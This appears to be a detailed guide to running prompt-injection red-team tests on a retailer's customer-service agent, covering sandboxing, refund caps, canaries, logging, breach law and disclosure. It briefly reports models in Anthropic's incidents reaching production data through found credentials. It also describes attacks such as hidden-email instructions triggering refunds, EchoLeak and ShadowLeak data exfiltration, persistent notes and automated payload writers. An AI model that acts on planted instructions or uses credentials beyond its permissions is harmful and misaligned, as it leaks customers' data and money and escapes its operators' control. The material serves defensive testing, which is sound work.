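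A block can also change what the agent does next. When OpenAI's products detect that an agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, they either ask the user to confirm the transfer, or block it and tell the agent to find another way. An agent blocked from opening the tracking page may likewise try sending an email instead. The log needs to record that the email followed a block, since the live agent might never have sent it.

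None of the retailer's tools runs code, and the retailer should keep it that way during the test. NVIDIA points out that a tool for writing files can amount to one for running code if another program later executes the file. If the retailer adds such a tool, the tool should run on a disposable machine with no passwords and no outbound traffic. There would still be a danger if that machine shared a folder with a system that has passwords and outbound traffic.

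### Human release and rollback

The retailer can also hold refunds in a queue until a person releases them. This works for the first few runs of a new payload, but becomes less reliable as volume grows, because people who approve forty identical requests stop reading them. OpenAI similarly warns that frequent alerts can train its users to click through without thinking. The reviewer also needs to see the order number and the card, since "refund £5" looks the same in an attack as in normal business.

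An approval step can hide the agent's behaviour too. If a person rejects the refund and the test report counts only completed refunds, the hijacked run looks safe. An agent that stops to ask permission can also make a run look safe. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt. But in the transcripts it often put off financial actions when the details were vague, so the researchers switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. The retailer can't change the prompt this way because it has to keep the live agent's instructions. Its approval queue should instead return a normal confirmation to the agent and let the person decide afterwards whether to issue the refund.

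Rollback means restoring a saved copy of the system, or snapshot, after a run. It suits a test database that nobody else uses. In all eight cases Waghmare and Sufi tested with text files, restoring the whole file also erased any work that someone had added after the agent's edit. Restoring the shared ticketing tenant to Monday morning's snapshot could erase a day of real customers' complaints, so the testers should delete their own notes one by one instead.

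Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo anything outside the system. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers restored an agent to a point just before an irreversible action it had already taken. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials, while 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, a restored agent tends to write its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new. An idempotency key created for the second request wouldn't match the first key either. After a rollback, the testers should therefore start a new run rather than let the agent continue the old one.

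### What 400 refund runs could cost

Suppose the testers plan 400 runs, issue_refund can pay at most £5 each time, and the payload works in 30% of runs. If every refund counts as lost money, the expected loss is 400 × 0.30 × £5 = £600. At that success rate, the total would usually fall between about £510 and £690, but the 30% is only an estimate from earlier runs, and a better payload could work more often. If each of the 400 runs issues one refund, the loss is £2,000.

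Even that ceiling assumes one refund per run, which a £5 limit per refund doesn't ensure. A payload could tell the agent to refund all twenty test orders. If the testers replaced the orders before each of the 400 runs, the worst case would be 400 × 20 × £5 = £40,000. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on total refunds, or a stub that pays out nothing.

A total cap of £100 covers twenty £5 refunds. At a 30% success rate, the agent would reach it after about 67 runs, and the cap would block every later refund. Testers who ignored this would record 20 successes in 400 runs and report a rate of 5%. It makes more sense to do the 400 runs with a stub and only twenty with real refunds. At one refund per run, the worst-case loss is then £100, the expected loss is £30, and the cap never affects the result.

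The tool refunds the full price of an order, so with the £5 limit it would reject a refund for a £140 coat. The test orders on SA-7 therefore have to be for items costing £5 or less, such as a pair of socks. The model might be more careful with £140 than with £5, which the testers can check by running the same payload at both prices in simulation.

The counter can also fail if two runs go on at once, because both may check the total before either has added to it. To prevent this, the program should reserve the money when the agent makes the request, without waiting for the processor to confirm. A separate refund account that holds only £100 is safer, if the processor offers one. A rate limit, such as one refund per minute, saves no money in the end, but it gives somebody time to notice a problem.

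### Attempted, blocked and completed actions

The test log should record a request when the model makes it, again if a control blocks it, and again if the service's own records show that the action happened. Suppose the agent requests a refund in 7 of the 20 runs on SA-7. The order restriction blocks one request because the agent picked the wrong order, the processor rejects two, and four refunds reach the test cards. The payload misleads the model in 7 of 20 runs, and money moves in 4 of 20 with these controls in place. If an engineer later removes the order restriction, more refunds could go through, and only the first figure reflects that risk.

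The blocked request for the wrong order would not count as a success under some definitions. AgentDojo's strict check, which *Render Before Reading* uses, counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* also reports a looser measure that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete details. A combined success rate can also hide differences between types of payload. In a test by Ying and colleagues, a model acting as judge marked 35.7% of runs as full successes when the payload only asked the agent to output a particular phrase, compared with 2.5% when the payload needed a tool call.

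A call that times out can't be assigned to any of these groups until someone checks the service's records. The agent's own report of what it did isn't enough, as Li's duplicates show.

### Checks before the first run

The engineer should test the controls by calling the tools through the agent's program without the model. A model might decline a suspicious request, which would make a broken control look sound.

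The engineer lists every path for outbound traffic from SA-7's machine. Besides the tools, these include the model host, error reporting, software updates and the look-ups that turn host names into addresses, which are easy to forget and can carry data out in the host name. On each path, the engineer sends a harmless request to a server that the testers own but haven't put on the action list, and confirms from that server's log that nothing arrived. An error message on SA-7 is weaker evidence, because a request can arrive even if the reply gets lost.

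The testers should check redirects separately. They can set up one page on pages.tester.example that forwards visitors straight to the unlisted server, and another that forwards them through a second page on the allowed host first. They should try a redirect sent by the allowed host's server, a redirect written into the page itself, and an image hosted on the unlisted server, since a tool may block one of these and allow the others.

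The engineer then sends an email with an unlisted address in each recipient field and checks that every copy lands in the testers' mailbox. The engineer also requests a refund just over £5, a second refund in the same run and, on a simulated account, one that would exceed the total. All three refund requests should fail and appear in the log as blocked. The checks take perhaps half a day, and the retailer should repeat them whenever someone changes the program, the network or an account.

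### Cleaning up afterwards

Clean-up is easier if, from the start, the testers keep a register of each payload and every place they put it. After they delete the original email, its text may remain in the deleted-items folder, the ticketing system's search index, an AI summary, a cached copy of a web page or the agent's own notes. An agent, including the live one, could read the payload again from any of these. Backups are harder to clean because the retailer can seldom edit them, and restoring one would bring the payload back. The retailer should therefore note which backups contain test material and when they expire.

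Agents with saved memory need particular attention. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, only 27 offer any way to roll back. The simplest solution is to give the agent a separate memory for the test and delete all of it afterwards.

The testers should also undo what the agent changed, including stock levels, accounting entries and customers' contact details. Then they remove the controls used only for the test. The email redirect is the most dangerous one to forget, because if someone later copies SA-7's settings to the live agent, real customers' emails will go to the testers. The retailer revokes the tokens last, since the testers need them for the clean-up.

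To check the result, the testers search every system for a distinctive phrase from each payload. They then send the agent an ordinary question as each test customer and read the full text that reaches the model, because it may include an old note that the search missed. The retailer doesn't control copies held by the model host and the mail providers, so it can only ask them to delete the copies and record their answers.

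### The controls for the retailer's agent

The table gives the controls for SA-7 once the vendors have agreed to the test.

| Tool | Worst effect with the live agent's permissions | What other systems may do | Control on SA-7 | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Gives the model every unread email and marks it as read | Change a ticket's status | Credentials for the test inbox only, with the emails reset to unread before each run | Delete payloads from the inbox, deleted items and search index |
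| search_customers | Gives the model any customer's record | Keep the record in logs at the model host | Credentials that return only customers TC-01 to TC-20 | Remove payloads from delivery instructions |
| fetch_page | Sends data out in a link, or triggers an action on a website | Forward the request to another host | Network blocks every host except pages.tester.example, and the tool refuses redirects to any other | Take the pages down and clear cached copies |
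| save_note | Leaves a false record that people or programs act on | Notify staff, preview links, summarise the note | Credentials for test tickets only, with notifications and webhooks off | Delete the notes and any summaries |
| send_email | Sends any customer's data to anyone | Reply automatically or forward the message | Program redirects unlisted recipients to the testers' mailbox, with at most five emails per run | Empty the mailboxes and remove the redirect |
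| issue_refund | Pays out the price of any order | Send a receipt, change the stock level and the accounts | Stub, except in twenty runs with real refunds, capped at £5 each, one per run and £100 in total | Return the money and correct the records |

The clauses that go with the table could read as follows.

1. An engineer classifies each tool by the worst call it would accept, after trying it on test data. Labels supplied by a tool's developer don't settle the class, and a tool that nobody has classified stays off.
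2. The agent's program, the tools' services or the network enforce every control. An instruction to the agent doesn't count as one.
3. Stubs return normal confirmations and keep their records consistent. If a test needs an error, the testers log that they caused it.
4. The program attaches an idempotency key to every real refund, or checks the processor's records before it allows a retry.
5. Real refunds go only to test cards and come from an account that holds no more than £100. For each payload's first three real refunds, a named person at the retailer sees the order and the card before releasing the money.
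6. The retailer lists every notification, webhook and automatic rule that a test action could trigger, and switches it off or sends its output to a recording address.
7. The log records attempted, blocked and completed actions separately, and names the control that blocked each one. Completed means that the service's own records show the action.
8. Before the first run, an engineer tests every outbound path, redirect, recipient field and cap without the model, and the testers keep the results. The engineer repeats the tests after any change to the program, network or accounts.
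9. Testers register each payload when they plant it. By 13 November they remove every copy they can reach, reverse the agent's changes, delete its test memory and remove the test-only settings. The retailer then revokes the test credentials, and the testers list any copies that remain with third parties or in backups.

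## Handling data, records and disclosure

The clean-up removes payloads from the retailer's systems, but a test also copies whatever the agent reads. If the coat email gets the agent to send out a customer's record, the email redirect may catch the message, but the record will already be in the run's transcript, the model host's logs and perhaps an error report. The rules therefore have to cover the data from the first look-up to the deletion of the last copy.

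### Where a customer's record goes

| Stage | In the coat email test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The test inbox, test tickets and customers TC-01 to TC-20 | Only invented people's data |
| What the payload extracts | A customer's address and delivery instructions | Payloads ask only for invented secrets |
| Where the data goes | A web link or an email | Only the testers' server and mailbox can receive it |
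| What the transcript keeps | The email, the customer's record and every tool call | Encrypted storage, with a list of named readers |
| What other companies keep | Logs at the model host, cloud host, mail providers and monitoring services | The retailer lists each copy and how long the company keeps it |

The model host can receive the same data several times because every request to the model includes the whole transcript. An address that search_customers returns on the second tool call goes to the host again with each later request. In a run that uses all six tools once, the host receives that address five times.

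The retailer may have negotiated good privacy terms for its live agent, but account M-311 is separate and may have the host's default settings. An engineer should compare how long the host keeps text from each account and whether it may train models on that text. Error-reporting services need the same check, since some save the full input when a call fails.

Testers can also create a copy by asking a second model to grade the transcripts. If another company hosts that model, the company receives everything the agent read, so it needs its own row in the consent table.

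### Google's test for stolen data

The best protection is to give the agent no real secrets to leak. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes such a test, using an agent that can read and send email for a user. Google gives the agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport or social security number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker controls the contents of that email and succeeds if the agent sends the private details to the attacker's address.

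Google measures each payload's success rate across a varied set of conversations. The attacker doesn't know what they contain, so the payload has to get the agent to find the private details itself. This is harder than getting it to repeat a number the attacker already knows to ask for. The retailer can do the same by running each payload against several test customers with different secrets.

Three automated attacks write and refine Google's payloads. Two of them use a score from the target system that estimates how likely each version is to succeed. A fraudster emailing the retailer would not have this score, so these two attacks are a demanding test. The third uses only the agent's text output.

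In Google's scenario, the secret is already in the conversation when the malicious email arrives, whereas the retailer's agent would have to look it up. The retailer should therefore put its invented secrets in the customer database and record separately whether the agent read one and whether it sent one out.

### Designing a canary

A canary is a unique fake secret that testers plant so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak. A good place for the retailer's canary is the delivery instructions on a test order, since real customers sometimes leave private details there. The instructions could ask the courier to use a parcel locker, with the canary KV7M2QXD as the locker code.

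The testers' software should generate a new code before every run. Eight characters drawn at random from a set of 32 letters and digits allow about a trillion codes, so two runs are very unlikely to share one. If Monday's and Tuesday's runs shared a code, the agent could send out on Tuesday a copy left in a note on Monday, which would make Tuesday's payload look successful. The testers can also put a second canary in a record that the payload doesn't mention, to see whether the agent takes more than the attacker asked for.

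The code and other invented details must be useless to anyone who obtains them, so no real locker should accept the code. The UK's telecoms regulator reserves the mobile numbers 07700 900000 to 900999 for drama, so they are safe to use for test customers. A fake access key in a real company's format is a poor choice because that company's automatic searches for leaked keys may flag it.

The agent also has to treat the code as private. A label such as CANARY-1 would reveal the test, and the model might not treat even a realistic code as sensitive. Testers can check by sending an ordinary request for the code from an unrelated test address. If the agent discloses it, that is a serious finding, but a later leak of the code would be weak evidence of injection. Testers should also run the usual washing question without a payload to check whether the code leaks without an attack.

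Only pages.tester.example and the testers' mailbox should collect canaries, and the testers should check both as well as the agent's logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The attacker used a crafted email to tell the agent to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The request came from the service's own machines, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. A leak from the retailer's test could likewise come from an unexpected machine. The testers' server opens its pages only to SA-7's address, but it should also log refused requests, because one may contain the canary.

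The testers should search the raw text of each message for both the code and common encodings of it, because searching for the exact code alone can miss a leak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, that let an attacker's email hide inbox data in a link as invisible characters. A person should also read any email that went to an unexpected recipient, as the agent might have split the code up or described it in words.

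### When real data or a working password appears

Invented records can still contain real data by accident. Someone might have made test order T-1012 by copying a real order and left the buyer's phone number in it, or an old note might contain the password for the courier's website.

A tester who notices that a tool has returned customer data should stop reading and write down the run number, the time, the tool and the type of data. That is usually enough proof. If the retailer needs to know whose data it was, the tester can add a customer number. Running more searches to find out how many people's records the agent can reach would expose more records, and the retailer can work out the number from the agent's permissions.

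Nobody should try the password, even once, because logging in could mean entering a system whose owner never agreed to the test. In Anthropic's incidents, models reached production data through found credentials. The tester should report that the password may work and let its owner check. The owner should then replace it, since deleting the transcript doesn't protect the account from anyone who still has a copy.

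The tester then calls the retailer's emergency contact and the person responsible for data protection. Calling is slower than posting a screenshot in a group chat, but it avoids putting the data on several more phones.

Meanwhile, the testers move the transcript to a folder that only two named people can open, and remove it from dashboards, search indexes and any queue for automatic grading. They shouldn't delete it immediately, because the retailer may need it to work out whom to notify. Once the retailer agrees, the testers delete it and log who deleted which copies and when. They also ask the model host to delete its copy, and they log the host's reply.

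### What breach law requires

A real customer's record in a tester's mailbox may count as a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The definition in Article 4 includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data or unauthorised access to it, and there is no general exemption for security tests. If the contract allows testers to see such records and makes the testing firm a data processor (a company that handles personal data on the retailer's instructions), the retailer could reasonably argue that it had authorised the access. That argument doesn't work if the agent sent the record to a stranger.

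Under Article 33, the retailer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the retailer to tell the affected people as well. A processor must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay, and the retailer must document every breach, including those it doesn't report. The retailer probably doesn't have to report a breach in which a tester sees one phone number and deletes it within the hour, but it probably does if a thousand home addresses reach a stranger's inbox.

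The 72 hours include weekends. If the testers call at 4 p.m. on Friday 6 November, the retailer has until 4 p.m. on Monday. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same deadline, and the EU's version may also apply if the retailer sells to people in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so the retailer's lawyers should check which rule is in force.

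In the United States, most retailers have to follow the breach laws of each state where affected customers live. California's law applies when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes that someone has. Its definition of personal information is narrower than the GDPR's. For example, it covers a name with a social security number but not a name with only a postal address. Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days to notify affected Californians.

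California also exempts good-faith acquisition of data by a company's employee or agent for the company's purposes, as long as nobody uses the data for anything else or discloses it further without authorisation. "Agent" here means a person or firm acting for the company, so contracted testers arguably qualify. HackerOne suggests that clear written authorisation may help distinguish testing from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but warns that the definition of such a breach is uncertain. The authorisation is therefore useful evidence, but the retailer still has to assess each exposure. Its vendor contracts may also set shorter deadlines than the law.

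### What to record for each run

Another tester should be able to repeat a run from its record without asking anyone what happened.

| Item | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Model | Full identifier and version, the account and the date |
| Prompts | The standing instructions and the staff member's request, word for word |
| Program and tools | Program version, each tool's permissions and limits, and which tools were stubs |
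| Payload | Exact text and formatting, where the testers planted it and when |
| Tool log | Every request with its arguments, every result, and whether the action was attempted, blocked or completed |
| Outcome | Whether the payload achieved its goal, which canaries arrived and who or what judged the result |
| Settings | Sampling settings, output length, step limit and any random seed |

The date matters because a model's name doesn't always identify a fixed version. Dingeto and Leeney list the full identifiers of the models they tested, but some, such as gpt-5.4, are general names, and a provider could change the model behind them.

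Minor settings can change the results too. In Dingeto and Leeney's first runs, 75 attacks on the Gemini 3 Flash family never reached the target because a limit on output length had cut off the attacking model's text. Dingeto and Leeney raised the limit and reran the affected scenarios. Without a record of the setting and the failures, someone could have mistaken those runs for successful resistance.

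Full transcripts also let testers check a verdict without repeating the attack. Dingeto and Leeney had a second model grade 178 stored attempts. Its verdict on whether the attack had done harm matched the first model's in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, the second model found harm that the first had missed.

A complete tool log can also help show why the agent acted. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang and colleagues restore a saved state from just before an action and replay the recorded tool results, so no tool runs again. They then replace the outside content with a cleaned version and see whether the model still proposes the action. The retailer's testers could do this with the coat email. If the refund request disappears when they remove the hidden notice, the notice probably caused the request. They should replay each version several times.

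### How long to keep the records

The transcripts most useful for repeating an attack can also be the most sensitive. Testing with invented customer data removes most of this conflict, because the transcripts then contain no real customer's details. They still contain a working payload and details of the retailer's defences, so the testers should encrypt them and keep them where no AI agent can search them.

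If a transcript contains real data, the testers can replace it with invented data of the same kind and run the attack again. If the attack still works, they can delete the original transcript without losing the finding. If it doesn't, the report should state that the original result couldn't be repeated.

No single retention period suits everything, so the rules should give a period and a reason for each type of material.

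| Material | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run records with only invented data, including payloads | 12 months | To test fixes and compare the next model version |
| Transcripts with real data | Until the breach assessment ends, and no more than 30 days unless the law or a regulator requires longer | To identify the people affected |
| Summary results without payloads | 3 years | To compare yearly tests |
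| Breach records and the deletion log, without the exposed data | 6 years | To cover the usual time limit for contract claims in England |
| Copies at vendors | Each vendor's stated period, which the retailer records before the test | The retailer can't delete them itself |

Keeping the records for twelve months is a compromise. A retailer that changes its model every few months could delete them sooner, because old results would be of little use in assessing the current agent. A retailer with a slow vendor might need to keep the payload until it can test the vendor's fix.

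### Whom to tell about a flaw

The testers report every finding to the retailer first, but the retailer can't always fix it. If issue_refund never checks whether a parcel came back, the retailer can add the check. If the model keeps following instructions in emails despite being clearly told to treat email text as untrusted, the testers should also tell the model's developer. If the ticketing system has a setting that should remove hidden text and doesn't, they should also tell the ticketing company. One attack may require reports to all three companies, and each should get only the details that concern its own part.

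EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how long this process can take even when one company owns the whole product. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot put confidential information in an image's web address, and the information leaked when the user's software loaded the image.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes its attack as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production AI system. That claim seems too strong, since the Copilot flaw in *Trust No AI* was discovered a year earlier and also exposed inbox data. EchoLeak was new because, unlike the earlier attack, it didn't need the user to click a link.

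Researchers at the startup Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing. Gruss considered the process unusually slow, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Goldman reports that the process took five months in total, although Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May.

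Aim and Microsoft both made the flaw public on 11 June. Its number in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is CVE-2025-32711. That number was reserved two months earlier, on 9 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Only Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. A score alone leaves out such assumptions, so a report to a vendor should describe what the attack did.

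Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no known attacks on them. The same applied to a later Copilot flaw, for which Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* lists transparency as the entry's purpose. A vendor may be tempted to say nothing about a flaw it can fix without its customers' help, but customers still need to know because they may have to find out whether anyone took their data. After a leak like ShadowLeak, only the provider may have logs that could show this, so the retailer should ask for a check of past activity as well as a fix.

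Many security researchers give vendors 90 days before publishing. For EchoLeak, that period would have ended in April or at the start of May, before Microsoft had finished. A deadline still puts useful pressure on a vendor that ignores a report, but the rules should allow an extension for one that is making progress. The April attempt also shows why testers should try variations of the payload after a vendor announces a fix.

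### How much of a payload to publish

Once a vendor has fixed a conventional bug, publishing the attack mainly endangers customers who haven't installed the update. An injection payload can remain dangerous for longer because it may work on other companies' agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. Some general strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

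That is also a reason to publish something. Gruss worried that attacks like EchoLeak could affect other companies' agents, and Aim hoped its research would prompt their developers to act. Those developers need to know how the attack works, but they can usually test their own agents without the exact email used in it.

Dziemian and colleagues released their material in tiers. Anyone can download the test environment, but not the main collection of attacks. They also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but on none of the closed models. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Only the UK and US government AI institutes received everything. The public attacks are therefore of limited use both to criminals targeting the main commercial models and to people defending them.

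AgentRedBench is stricter: Dingeto and Leeney published the benchmark's software but kept its 215 scenarios private. A developer who wants a score submits a system, and the maintainers review the request, run the test themselves and return overall success rates. Developers can ask for the verdict on each scenario, except for a hidden portion of about 20%. The maintainers never return the payloads or transcripts. They do this mainly to keep the scenarios out of models' training data, so that scores continue to measure resistance rather than memory. Reviewing requests also gives them a chance to spot misuse.

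Keeping the transcripts secret means outsiders can't check a disputed verdict against them. This matters more than usual because the researchers' employer would be grading possible competitors to its own filter. An independent reviewer with access to the transcripts would help. Secrecy is also limited here because the paper includes several example payloads to explain the attacks.

The retailer has much less to publish than either group. It should send the full coat email only to a vendor that needs it to reproduce a fault, and a description to anyone else. If the testing firm wants to publish after the fix, it can explain that hidden text was disguised as a notice from the returns desk and report the success rate, but leave out the wording. Other shops would learn what to test, while a fraudster would still have to come up with the wording.

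### The data clauses for the retailer's agent

The tables of run records and retention periods form part of these clauses.

1. The agent can read only invented people's data. Before the first run, an engineer checks the test records, orders and tickets for real personal data and working credentials.
2. Every run that tests for data theft has its own canary, which gives access to nothing. Testers collect canaries only at pages.tester.example and in the mailboxes at mail.tester.example, and the server logs refused requests.
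3. The retailer lists every company that will keep text from the test, including the host of any model that grades transcripts. Account M-311 has privacy settings at least as strict as the live agent's.
4. A tester who sees real data stops the run and records the run number, time, tool and type of data. Within an hour, the tester phones the on-call operations manager and the retailer's data protection lead.
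5. Nobody tries a credential that appears during the test. The retailer tells its owner the same day and asks for a replacement.
6. Testers restrict any transcript with real data to two named people. They delete it when the retailer agrees in writing, and log each deletion.
7. The testing firm acts as the retailer's data processor. The retailer decides whom the law requires it to notify, and the testing firm gives it the facts within 24 hours of discovery.
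8. Testers keep the run records encrypted, where no agent can read them. Payloads in this archive are the only ones exempt from removal by 13 November.
9. The retailer reports a flaw in a vendor's product within five working days. If it hasn't done so after ten, the testing firm may report the flaw without naming the retailer.
10. Nobody publishes a working payload from this test. The testing firm may publish a description once the vendor has fixed the flaw and a new test confirms it, or 90 days after the report if the vendor has stopped responding. The retailer can remove anything that identifies it or its customers.

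## Which attacks are allowed, how many attempts, and what counts as success

The rules should state which payloads testers may write and how many times they may try each one. A tester who sends the coat email 300 times without getting a refund learns much more than one who stops after five failed attempts, although both can report a success rate of zero.

### What the attacker knows and controls

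Every test makes assumptions about the attacker, and assumptions that favor the attacker produce higher success rates. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Few real attackers know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound. The competition was stricter than a real attack in one respect, because participants had only one message to work with, while a fraudster can answer the retailer's reply and try again.

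An ordinary fraudster can see the shop's website, the agent's replies and whether a refund arrives. A former employee might also know the agent's standing instructions and the names of its six tools. The retailer should give its testers the former employee's knowledge, because they have two weeks and a fraudster may have a year. When a payload works, the testers can remove the inside details and run it again to see whether any customer could have written it.

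The rules should also limit what the testers control. In the tests in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), the attacker places text in one outside source and can't change the user's request or step in once the run has started. The same limits suit the retailer: the staff member's request stays the same in every run, and the testers put the payload in the inbox, a test order's delivery instructions or a page on their own server. The testers should keep a separate record of attacks that use two channels, such as an email that sends the agent to a malicious tracking page, so that the retailer knows which channel to fix.

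### Harmless goals and forbidden content

A test payload needs a goal that does no damage but is about as hard to achieve as the real one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, describes experiments with five goals. The mildest was to send a stranger an innocuous email, and the worst was to steal and delete a user's five largest files and then demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but attacks succeeded far more often with some goals than with others.

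The retailer should therefore keep the harmful action and change only what it acts on. A payload can ask the agent to refund £5 on a test order instead of £140 on a real one, or to reveal a canary instead of a real address. Asking the agent to put an odd word in its reply would also be safe, but it would show only that the agent follows stray instructions when they are harmless.

Whatever an attack's goal, its payload shouldn't contain working malware, real people's details or a real company's name as the supposed sender. Threats need a more careful rule, because real attackers use them. In the competition, attempts that promised the model rewards or threatened it with punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, among the highest rates for any technique. The retailer's testers may threaten the agent with a bad rating, but they shouldn't write that somebody will get hurt unless the refund goes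 through, because an employee might read the ticket and call the police.

### Payloads that persist or spread

A payload persists if a later run can read it. For example, the coat email might get the agent to save a note that all of this customer's refunds are pre-approved, and the agent might wrongly act on it the next day. The retailer needs to know whether this attack works, but a leftover note would spoil other results. The testers can use one test ticket and two linked runs, count both runs as one attempt, and delete the note before doing anything else.

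A payload spreads if it gets the agent to pass it on. Testers can show that the agent would do this by getting it to send the payload once to a mailbox that no AI system reads. Letting a second agent act on the copy would reveal little more about the first agent, and the scope lists already rule it out.

### When another AI writes the payloads

Testers may want to use an AI model to write payloads, since it can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. The attacking model needs its own limits because, like the models in Anthropic's incidents, it has instructions to attack something.

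Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built such a system. It chooses promising techniques from a library, writes a payload, and receives the agent's final output and the result of the attack. It revises the payload until the attack works or it reaches a maximum number of attempts, typically about ten. Another model then analyzes the successes and failures and updates the library. Each model runs in a separate session, and an ordinary program passes text between them.

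The sessions run in Claude Code, a coding agent that can execute commands on its machine unless somebody restricts it. The retailer's attacking model doesn't need that ability and should only return text, which a program can then check for unlisted addresses and place in the simulated inbox. The attacking model gets no web access, no mail account and no passwords for SA-7, and a person reads each payload before it goes to the staging copy. The company that hosts the attacking model also needs a row in the consent table, since its terms may forbid writing attacks.

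The budget should cover every attempt, including those that the attacking model discards. Methods vary widely in how many attempts they need. Wang and colleagues note that attackers trained by trial and error often need tens of thousands of queries to the target, which is far too many for a two-week test. The retailer can instead use a method that refines payloads without training, and cap attempts, spending and time.

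### Why fixed payloads understate the risk

CAISI found that testers can badly underestimate the danger if they use only published attacks, which are cheap and easy to repeat. It tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the tasks in a simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks that they had not used to develop the attacks.

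The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about a particular target. The model is long out of date, and the 81% doesn't apply to current agents. Setting some tasks aside for measurement is still good practice. The retailer's testers can develop payloads with ten test customers and measure them with the other ten.

Fixed attacks also become less useful as models improve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it dropped a benchmark from that work because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

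A defence that stops fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SecOPD, which trains a model to resist injections. Earlier studies of such training had reported success rates near zero for fixed attacks. An automated attacker that could rewrite its payload up to 248 times hijacked the SecOPD model in 12 of 40 tasks.

The retailer should keep a small fixed set of payloads for comparing versions of its agent, and spend most of its attempts on payloads that testers adapt to the agent. If it starts with borrowed payloads, it should choose ones that have beaten robust models. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked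 on Opus.

### Why a rate needs a number of attempts

The competition's results look very different depending on the denominator. The 8,648 successes made up 3.2% of all attempts. But participants usually looked at the agent's response before requesting a verdict, and they requested only 67,634 verdicts, of which 12.8% were successes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

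An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a payload that works 2% of the time, that chance is about 33% after twenty attempts and 87% after a hundred. A fraudster can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, so the retailer should ask how many it would receive before somebody noticed.

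In the competition, 1.0% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on 21 of the competition's scenarios, with about ten attempts at each, and broke nine of them, or 42.9%. Ten independent attempts at 1% would break only about one scenario in ten, so most of the difference presumably comes from a better attacker. A buyer comparing models for safety who saw only the two percentages could easily miss that the first is a share of attempts and the second a share of scenarios.

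When a payload never succeeds, the report should still give an upper bound on its success rate. If it fails in all of 300 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that a payload with that success rate would fail 300 times in a row only 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates the bound. The planned real-refund runs could provide at most 20 straight failures, which would leave a bound of about 14%.

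### The 50% requirement

OpenAI's bounty programme requires an injection to work at least half the time, but the announcement doesn't specify how many runs a researcher needs to show this. A small number isn't enough, because the estimate would be too imprecise. If a payload works in five runs out of ten, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 24% to 76%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
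|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
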